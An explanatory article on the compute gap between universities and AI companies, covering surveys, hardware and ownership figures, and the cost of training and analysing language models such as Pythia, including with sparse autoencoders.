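# The compute gap between universities and AI companies, and how it affects which models researchers study

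## What it takes to study a model

AI companies have far more computing power than universities, a difference called the compute gap. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the hardware used for 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Teams with company authors reported machines about five times as powerful as those of other teams. Comparisons of the largest training runs show a much wider gap.

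How much the compute gap limits university researchers depends on what they want to find out. Sending a model a list of questions takes a laptop and a little money. Finding out why it gives the answers it does, or which part of its training led to them, can take hardware that few universities own.

### Basic terms

Most of the research at issue concerns language models. A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by adding one token to the text and repeating the calculation. Its parameters, often called weights, are the numbers set during training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input, so they change with each input while the parameters stay the same.

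Compute is the computing power used to train, run or analyse a model. It comes mostly from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Researchers measure compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication) or in GPU-days (one GPU running for a day). FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed.

Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, according to Singh (2026) in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion FLOP to add one token to a text. Training takes about three times as much per token, because it also works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, therefore uses the rule of thumb that training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this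 rule, training a model of 3 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has under three times as many parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a hundred times more.

Converting FLOP into GPU-days is less exact, because real training runs more slowly than a GPU's listed speed. NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU common in universities, is listed at 310 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, the 3-billion-parameter model would take about 670 GPU-days to train. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, timed training steps on typical university hardware and found that untuned code took six times as long as estimates based on listed speeds. Careful tuning made training about four times faster on average.

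Training comes in stages. The first and usually most expensive is pre-training, in which developers train a model from scratch on a large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for the leading models, and developing such a system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, for example to adapt it to legal drafting.

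Toy models are at the opposite end of the scale. Researchers make them tiny or simplified so that they can isolate one phenomenon and analyse it completely. Researchers often train these models on a synthetic task, an artificial problem whose rules they set themselves. A standard example is modular addition, in which the model learns to add two numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock, where five hours after ten is three. Because researchers know the rule, they can check any account of how the model solves the problem against the right answer.

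Companies also differ in how much of a model they share. With a closed model, the company keeps the parameters to itself. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer has published the training data. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved partway through training. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are the usual examples of fully open models, and all three are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

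### Five ways of studying a model

The method that requires the least access is sending a model questions through a company's service, in a chat window or through an API, which lets other software submit requests. Outsiders usually have no other way to study a closed model. A researcher's budget limits how many questions they can send, and the company decides what the service returns and how long to keep providing it.

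Using a model through a company's service is enough to show that a system can do something, but it is a weak basis for broader claims, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). Companies change their models, sometimes without notice. OpenAI had March and June 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the two versions of a model differed by as much as 60% in their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers. Companies also retire models, and nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that comparison. There may also be hidden instructions, filters or a web search between the user and the model, so an outsider cannot tell which component produced an answer.

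Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for studies of how people use deployed products, but reject high reported performance as a reason to choose one for most other work. Their position is sound where the aim is to rank or compare models. It helps less with studying behaviour that appears only in frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. Outside researchers studying such behaviour can be limited to a demonstration that may not be repeatable a year later.

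Running downloaded weights removes several of these difficulties. The version is fixed, nothing unknown sits between the researcher and the model, and the researcher sees the probability of every possible next token instead of one finished answer. Researchers can use these probabilities to study questions that text alone cannot settle. For example, to test whether a model has learned grammar, they can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and to the same sentence with one error. Asking a chatbot which sentence is correct is a different test that favours models with more practice at answering questions.

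Researchers studying a model are usually limited by memory rather than arithmetic, because a GPU has to hold the model's parameters in order to use them. Singh calculates that an NVIDIA H100, the successor to the A100, uses about 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity when it generates one text at a time, because fetching the parameters from memory takes much longer than the calculations. A researcher without enough memory can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, but the company then decides how much of the output to expose.

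Much interpretability research depends on reading and changing a model's internal activations to explain its behaviour. A researcher might record the activations for two sentences, copy some of them from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, those activations play a part in producing the output. Researchers can't study mechanisms this way in closed models, because they need the model's internal states, and Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose provider supplies them.

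Memory is again the main constraint, but storage is also one. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that makes 1.3 megabytes per token, so saving these activations for one million tokens takes 1.3 terabytes. Two public services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, eDIF, reduce these demands by running widely used open-weight models on shared machines and letting researchers work on the activations remotely for free. Researchers who rely on these services can study only the hosted models.

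Fine-tuning lets researchers change a model and observe the effects. It suits questions about how easily behaviour shifts, such as whether a few harmful examples are enough to undo a model's safety training. It needs much more memory than running the model, because the GPUs must hold the parameters, a proposed correction for each one, the optimizer's running records and the activations of the current batch. With Adam, the most common optimizer, the first three take four numbers per parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, that is 560 GB before activations, which would fill seven 80 GB GPUs.

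Methods that need less compute, such as the well-known LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of added ones. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service; Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example. Customers of these services are limited by what the provider permits. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) points out that they can use only the options the provider exposes.

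Pre-training with controlled variations gives the most complete access. The researcher trains several models that differ in one respect, such as the data, the architecture or the training objective, and can then attribute differences in behaviour to that respect. Khandelwal and colleagues use CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned from images and their captions, to illustrate what happens when such experiments come too late. CLIP performed much better than its predecessors, and researchers credited its contrastive objective, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption. Controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that they had given the objective too much credit.

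Repeating a training run with different random starting values shows whether a finding comes from the method or from chance in a single run. Each repeat, like each variation in the training setup, is a full training run, so the GPU-days available limit how many a researcher can do. Even Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Fully open models are a partial substitute because researchers can use their checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared during training without running the training themselves, but only for the variations the developer chose to make.

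Full access doesn't have to be expensive, however. Someone who trains a toy model on modular addition controls every detail of its training and can read every activation, and the whole experiment may run on one cheap GPU. This degree of access becomes expensive when the model is large.

### How much memory a model needs

Researchers can use a large open-weight model only if they have enough GPU memory to hold it. In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB. An A100 GPU, which cost about $19,000 in 2024, has up to 80 GB, so holding the model takes two, with 20 GB left over. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 2 TB, or at least 25 of these GPUs.

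In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey of 50 academic researchers, a typical respondent had four GPUs for a few days at a time. Four A100s have 320 GB of memory in total, which holds at most 160 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, with no room left for activations.

| Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB, 2 GPUs | 70 GB, 1 GPU | 35 GB, 1 GPU |
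| 160 billion | 320 GB, 4 GPUs | 160 GB, 2 GPUs | 80 GB, 1 GPU |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB, 25 GPUs | 1 TB, 13 GPUs | 500 GB, 7 GPUs |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB, 70 GPUs | 2.8 TB, 35 GPUs | 1.4 TB, 18 GPUs |

*Minimum number of 80 GB GPUs needed to hold the parameters alone.*

The lower rows describe real models. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at the one-trillion-parameter scale. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that it would be the largest known open-weight model once Moonshot released the weights.

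Activations add to these figures. While a model generates text, it stores certain activations for every earlier token, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. For Llama-3-70B the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, and Singh calculates that one text of 128,000 tokens adds 42 GB. This brings the total to 182 GB, which is too much for two GPUs. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) notes that long texts and many simultaneous users can raise memory use to two or three times what the parameters alone require.

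Storing each parameter less precisely reduces the memory a model needs. At half a byte per parameter, models of 24 to 30 billion parameters fit on a single consumer GPU with 24 to 32 GB, according to *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI grading of student work. The study describes the memory requirements of very large models as hard to justify in a typical academic setting. Some developers now publish their models in compact formats. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro as having 1.6 trillion parameters in a mixture of half-byte and one-byte formats, so it would need between 10 and 20 of the 80 GB GPUs instead of 40.

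When the researcher does the rounding, the rounded model is slightly different from the one the developer released, and its activations differ too. Like many large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token (49 billion of 1.6 trillion). This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different parameters, so all 1.6 trillion have to be available.

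### Two separate questions

The compute gap can be measured by the hardware behind published papers, the FLOP used in the largest training runs, or the GPUs available to each researcher, and its size depends on the measure. A large gap does not by itself show that compute determines which models researchers study. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the share of papers from purely academic teams is lower in research topics whose abstracts mention compute more often. This could be because academics lack the hardware or because they prefer other topics, and the same paper observes that academic research is more diverse and does not always need much compute.

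Researchers' own statements support the hardware explanation. Most respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware, although the sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth, so it may overrepresent people dissatisfied with their compute. However, companies with very large amounts of compute also publish research on toy models, which a shortage of GPUs cannot explain.

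## How large the gap is, by each way of measuring it

Estimates of the compute gap range from no clear difference to more than a thousandfold. The gap is largest when measured by the chips that companies and universities own or rent. Companies also train far more large models. The gap is much smaller in the hardware used for individual papers, and in a 2022 survey, academics and company staff reported using similar amounts of GPU time for their biggest projects.

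### Who owns the hardware and who uses it

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. It includes any system with AI chips that, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the speed of the leading system. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 GPUs. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belongs to the AI company xAI and had 200,000 GPUs. Colossus is more than 50 times as fast as Summit, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion.

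The speed of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold each year, against 1.9-fold for leading government and university systems. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years. In March 2025, El Capitan, the fastest known public system, had 22% of Colossus's speed. Companies' share of the total speed in the dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

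The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so one more large system could change the shares noticeably. The true company share is probably higher, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. A more important limitation here is that Pilz and colleagues put government laboratories and universities in one category. El Capitan belongs to a government laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, so comparing it with Colossus understates how far behind universities are.

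Figures for individual universities are older and less systematic. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists purchases of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, then the best available. Harvard bought 384 in 2023, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced a purchase of 600 and Princeton one of 300. In the same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000. The brief puts the overall gap at more than 1,000 times, which is also roughly the ratio of Meta's order to Princeton's. The three universities were among the best equipped in the world, so most others had less.

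More recent estimates cover the companies but not the universities. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The other 29% includes the chips of smaller cloud companies, Chinese companies and AI developers, so it is not the universities' share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also assigns a significant minority of all chips to unspecified "other" customers.

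OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each of five frontier labs uses for all purposes, including serving customers.

| Organisation | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | December 2025 |
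| Anthropic | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | December 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | December 2025 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | December 2025 |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 | 2024 |
| Harvard University | 384 | 2023 |
| Princeton University | 300 | 2024 |

*Company figures are median estimates of total use, with 90% ranges. University figures are single announced purchases and leave out any other GPUs the university has.*

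The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported that capacity as electrical power, which Epoch AI converted into chips. Even the low end of each range is at least about a thousand times the largest university purchase. The dates in the table differ, which affects the comparisons because capacity is growing fast. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, roughly 640 times the Texas purchase of that year. A year later, OpenAI had more than four times that capacity.

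The gap in spending is similar. The consultancy BCG compares the largest academic computing commitment in US history, a ten-year, $457 million facility at the University of Texas at Austin, to what one large cloud company spends in weeks. BCG's own figures imply a larger gap. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, an average of about $280 million per company per day. At that rate, $457 million would last one of them less than two days.

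### Who trains the large models

Besides comparing the hardware in papers, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 machine learning models that were notable for advancing the state of the art, being historically important or being among the most cited of their time. They left out models that qualified only through wide use, because companies, which have customers, would dominate that group. They then looked at large-scale models, the quarter that used the most training compute relative to other models of the same period.

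University laboratories produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Company-only teams produced about 81% in 2022. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. The largest model that an academic-led team had trained on unlabelled data was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. The team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, but used less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

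China may be a partial exception. Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models developed outside companies. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute this to state-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which provide money and compute for large training runs.

In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and universities produced 15, according to Stanford HAI's brief. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models for 2025, including 87 from companies, one from a university, and five made by companies and universities together. Counts differ somewhat between editions because Epoch AI, which supplies the data, keeps adding models to its database, but that is unlikely to account for the fall from 15 to one.

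Company models are also larger than academic ones. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found them 29 times larger on average in a 2023 *Science* article cited by BCG. Stanford HAI says many are more than 50 times larger. The gap in training compute is probably wider than either size ratio, because developers usually train larger models on more text.

The criteria for a notable model favour large ones, since training with more compute is a common way to set a record. A modest model that a university group trains to answer a scientific question rarely qualifies, and a group that only studies an existing model's activations adds nothing to the count. The counts are therefore good evidence of who builds frontier models but poor evidence of who studies models. They also aren't independent of each other or of the hardware figures, because the AI Index takes its model counts from Epoch AI, and Epoch AI researchers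 co-wrote both Pilz and colleagues' paper and Besiroglu and colleagues' paper.

### What hardware papers report

Besiroglu and colleagues found a gap at NeurIPS 2021 that is much smaller than any of these ratios. The machines that company teams reported using had, on average, about five times the peak speed of those that academic teams reported. Some company teams had about the same hardware as academics, while around 30% had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academic team. A typical company paper may therefore have needed no more computing power than a university had.

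The comparison has two limits. Besiroglu and colleagues counted a team as industry if any author worked for a company, so the industry group includes university researchers who had access to a partner's machines. Peak speed also doesn't account for how long a team used its hardware. When they examined 519 of the papers individually, they could estimate training compute for only 109 models, too few to compare total FLOP instead.

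In a study of about 1.2 million papers on the 25 largest machine learning topics from 2012 to 2021, purely academic teams were scarcer in topics that mentioned compute more often. A 10% rise in compute-related words was associated with a 1.73% lower academic share, or 2.76% lower in language modelling. Over the same period, use of these words grew by 17.8% in academic abstracts and by 33.0% in company abstracts.

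The list of words came from abstracts about models that took at least 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. It includes "GPU" and "parallelism", but also "size", "days" and "expensive", which can appear in papers unrelated to large-scale computing. Besiroglu and colleagues report that other reasonable lists produce broadly the same result. This supports the claim that academics are less present where compute matters most, but it doesn't measure how much compute any of the teams had.

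### The 2022 survey of researchers

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), conducted mostly in June 2022. Of the 410 people who completed the survey, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry.

Gelles and colleagues asked respondents about the most compute-intensive project they had worked on in the previous five years. Academics had spent significantly less money on compute than company staff, but the difference in GPU-hours was not statistically significant (p = 0.200).

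On most of the other questions, respondents also gave compute less weight than other constraints. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

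One reason Gelles and colleagues could find similar GPU-hours while Besiroglu and colleagues found a fivefold difference in hardware is that a GPU-hour measures time, regardless of how fast the GPU is. Pilz and colleagues found that the chips in leading systems became about 1.6 times faster each year, so an hour on a new chip does as much as about two and a half hours on one from two years earlier. If academics use older or cheaper GPUs, which Gelles and colleagues mention as a possibility, equal GPU-hours hide a difference in FLOP. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found a similar split. The number of GPUs had no consistent relationship with how many papers institutions published, but total speed did, and companies dominated the top of the range.

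Academics' lower spending fits this explanation but does not prove it. Academics were more likely than company staff to use machines their organization had already paid for (82% against 52%), and some may have entered a cost of zero. Cloud companies also often give academics discounts. Gelles and colleagues preferred to measure compute in GPU-hours for these reasons, and because more respondents could answer in GPU-hours than in dollars.

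The survey also measured extremes poorly. It grouped GPU-hours into bands, and the highest was "more than 500,000". Colossus, with 200,000 GPUs, uses that many in two and a half hours. A project just over 500,000 GPU-hours and one a hundred times larger would fall into the same band, and very few respondents chose the highest bands. Outsiders cannot check how much the heaviest users differed, because restrictions from the university's ethics board prevent the release of individual responses, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*.

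The measured gap also depends on who counts as industry. Gelles and colleagues found company staff partly through papers at leading AI venues and partly through LinkedIn, where they looked for AI engineers and for technical staff at 46 startups. Anyone who built, developed, studied or maintained AI systems at least some of the time could take part. The resulting group of 120 people probably includes many engineers who never train a large model, and frontier lab researchers can only be a small part of it. Besiroglu and colleagues, by contrast, define industry as companies whose staff publish at NeurIPS.

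The mailing lists held about 31,000 addresses, and 533 people answered the survey in full or in part, which is under 2% if everyone received it. With a sample this small, the lack of a significant difference in GPU-hours is weak evidence that the two groups used the same amount.

Some answers are more consistent with a gap. More academics than company staff said that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. The academics who used the most compute were more worried about future access than any other group. One respondent described choosing projects that a lack of compute would not block, and said there were several lifetimes' worth of them. People who choose projects this way will report few compute problems, even if they might have studied something else with more GPUs. Gelles and colleagues suggest that this kind of self-selection may explain why heavy users worry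 most.

The survey is reasonable evidence that in 2022 most AI researchers, in both universities and companies, worked at a scale where compute was one of several constraints. It has little bearing on frontier labs, and it is old, since respondents described projects from about 2017 to mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. The NeurIPS figures are a year older than the survey, so age does not explain why the two disagree, but neither is a reliable guide to the size of the gap in 2026.

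### How much of a company's compute its researchers can use

A company's total also overstates what its researchers can use, because much of it goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to run its products. Half of OpenAI's total at the end of the year would still be about 870,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final training of new models.

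The research share at Google is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute and that about half of this goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that use Google's own models. Google DeepMind shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems, and probably uses slightly under half of Google's total. The analysis also concludes that the five largest frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its estimates are more tentative than Epoch AI's standard data.

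Individual researchers then compete for what remains. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, describes this competition at Google, based on interviews with current and former employees. Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, noticed that the company's Gemini model could not tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on the problem but concluded that he would not get enough compute at Google, and left to found a company.

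Google keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, according to Dai, but supply is tight while the company trains large models. In 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more compute often turn to short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said some researchers at top labs work on language models even if their interests lie elsewhere, because language models are the priority and researchers who work on other things may get no chips.

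Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, instead gave its researchers credits to buy chip time in an internal market where prices rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday.

Most of the people the report names have left Google, and several now run startups that compete with it for staff, so they have reasons to stress its faults. None of them says how many chips a researcher received. Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its most important priorities. This doesn't contradict the complaints, which are mostly about what Google treats as important. Anna Goldie, another former researcher, said Google had offered her more compute to stay and that her startup, which has raised $335 million, has secured about as much.

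Because companies ration compute internally, a company's total compute does not show what a particular researcher there could have studied. Someone at Google who publishes on a tiny model may have preferred it, or may not have had the chips for a larger one. Even so, a researcher whose project matches company priorities can have access to far more hardware than any university owns, and an academic cannot get that access by changing topic.

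### Differences among universities

Universities differ widely from one another too. BCG estimates that about ten universities in the world have the technical depth, money and scale to compete with leading companies in developing foundational models, and that another 20 to 30 could stand out in particular areas. It does not explain how it reached these numbers. The first estimate is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's 2024 statement that no university can build a frontier system that matches industry's, or with the one notable model that universities produced on their own in 2025. BCG's tiers are more useful as a rough ranking than as evidence that the top universities can keep up with companies.

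Spending data give better evidence on the spread between universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an article for the Computing Community Consortium, covers 146 US universities in the R1 category, those with the most research activity. The median R1 university in states that qualify for EPSCoR, a federal programme for states that have historically received little research funding, spent $6.1 million on computing research in the 2024 financial year. The median in other states was $14.9 million.

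The best-funded departments are also pulling away from the rest. Allen and Taufer cite an annual survey of US computing departments that award PhDs. In its most recent year, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Over a similar period, the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%, although its total funding held steady. All these figures cover computing research in general, including salaries and fields that need few GPUs, so they indicate departments' ability to buy compute, not how much they have.

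Figures for computing time come from shared national systems, which researchers across the country can apply to use. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the time. Some concentration is expected, since R1 universities do most of the research that needs large machines. Allen and Taufer do not say what share of computing researchers work there. However, other universities usually have less hardware of their own to use instead.

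## How a small budget limits the choice of model

Most academic researchers plan their experiments around the handful of GPUs they can reserve, which limits the size of model they can train from scratch. They have much more freedom when they study a model somebody else has trained.

### What a typical researcher can use

Khandelwal and colleagues ran their survey for three weeks in April 2024. The 50 respondents came from 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60% were PhD students. The questions covered the GPUs available to one person or project, not the total for a laboratory or department.

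Most respondents could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use them for weeks. The usual choices were the RTX 3090 (a desktop GPU with 24 GB of memory, about $1,300), the A6000 (48 GB, $4,800), and the A100. Only 10% had access to H100s. Few could rent more GPUs, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Buying was also cheaper over time. A machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

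Two-thirds of respondents (66%) rated their access to GPUs at three or lower on a five-point scale, where three meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs for purposes such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with fewer than one billion parameters.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, most of them from universities. It asked what computing resources each project had used, not what its authors could have used. The most common answer in every year was one to four GPUs, given for roughly half of the projects or more. The survey team could compare the answers with the published text for 140 papers, and in 46% of these the project had used more GPUs than the paper reported.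 Some respondents explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper.

The typical number of GPUs seems to have changed little, although the GPUs have improved. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that the computing power reported at three leading language-processing conferences rose between 2020 and 2025, mainly because of newer GPUs and medium-sized groups of them. That study includes company papers, so it does not show what computing power an academic can reserve in 2026. Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey for that information.

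### How long one training run takes

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train well-known models on academic hardware. For each combination of model and GPUs, they found the largest batch of data that fitted in memory, timed only a few training steps on random data, and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original recipe.

They repeated this with up to 22 combinations of memory-saving settings and kept the fastest. One setting recomputes some activations instead of storing them, another divides the optimizer's state among the GPUs, and a third moves that state to the computer's main memory. None of these settings changes the original training recipe.

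The Pythia models suit this comparison because they differ in size but each trained on the same number of tokens, about 300 billion. The benchmark puts training time on four A100s at 3 days for the model with 160 million parameters, 18 days for 1 billion, 71 days for 2.8 billion and 170 days for 6.9 billion.

Real projects would probably take longer than these times, because the benchmark leaves out some of the overhead of a full run and newer models train on more text. OLMo-1B trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B, so training it once would take about 180 days on the same four GPUs.

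### What a controlled experiment costs

Suppose a researcher compares four mixes of training data to see whether the mix affects how well a model learns grammar. To allow for chance differences between runs, she trains five models per mix, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random starting values), for a total of 20 runs.

| Model | One run, four A100s | 20 runs, four A100s | 20 runs, four H100s | Runs that fit in 123 days, four A100s |
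|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3 days | 60 days | 40 days | 41 |
| Pythia-410M | 12 days | 240 days | 120 days | 10 |
| Pythia-1B | 18 days | 360 days | 160 days | 6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 71 days | 3.9 years | 1.7 years | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 170 days | 9.3 years | 3.8 years | 0 |

*Calculated from Khandelwal and colleagues' tuned training times, with the GPUs running without a break.*

The last column uses the median project length in the survey of first authors, 123 days. In that time, four A100s can finish the experiment twice at 160 million parameters but only half of it at 410 million, and they cannot finish a single run at 6.9 billion. Training a separate model on each GPU doesn't help. A single A100 needs 14 days to train Pythia-160M, so all 20 runs would take 70 days, compared with 60 when the four GPUs train each model together.

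A researcher with a small budget could use fewer seeds or data mixes, but that would make it harder to tell a real effect from chance. Using a smaller model is often the better compromise for a question about training, because it lets her keep the full experimental design.

The budget rules out models of several billion parameters for this kind of work, but researchers can still study a real language model instead of a toy model trained on a task like modular addition. Pythia-160M was trained on ordinary text, and four A100s are enough for the 20-run experiment.

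Toy models have a stronger advantage when a question needs hundreds of runs, for example to map how the amount of data, the learning rate and the size of the model together affect a result. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training and evaluating one of its toy models took about 30 minutes on an RTX 3090. A thousand such runs would take four of these GPUs about five days, while a thousand runs of Pythia-160M would take four A100s more than eight years.

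Experiments on a finished model take far less compute than experiments that require training one. At two FLOP per parameter per token, running one million tokens through Pythia-6.9B takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what its training took. An A100 would need less than a minute at its listed speed, and under eight minutes at a tenth of that speed. A researcher can therefore compare several sets of prompts on a model she could never have trained, provided that it fits in memory. But she has no control over the training, so she has much less evidence about which part of it caused the model's behaviour.

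### The cost of analysing activations

Some methods for studying trained models also need a lot of compute. The best-documented example is training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to break a model's activations into interpretable parts.

SAEs address the problem that a single neuron, one number among a language model's activations, is active for many unrelated concepts. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses the concept of relativity when a text is about Einstein and the concept of eggs when it is about omelettes, but rarely uses both at once.

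An SAE is a small neural network that takes the activations at one place in the model for one token, a list of n numbers called x, and rewrites them as a longer list f(x) that is mostly zeros. It then tries to rebuild x from that list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define the two steps as:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b are the SAE's parameters, and σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀. The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second counts the nonzero entries of f(x), so λ sets how strongly training favours having few nonzero entries over rebuilding x accurately. Each entry of f(x) corresponds to one direction in the activations, usually called a feature. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, and they work out what each one represents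 by reading the texts in which it is active. For example, one feature in Google DeepMind's release responds to idioms.

An SAE can learn a feature only if that feature occurs in its training data, so it needs activations from a lot of text. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion to 16 billion tokens per SAE. For Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters, storing the activations of 8 billion tokens from one place in the model takes about 110 TB. The team took activations from three places in each of the model's 42 layers.

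Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of Gemma 2 27B. It contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions trained with different sparsity penalties. Lieberum and colleagues report that making it took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, while Google DeepMind's announcement gives a figure of about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute.

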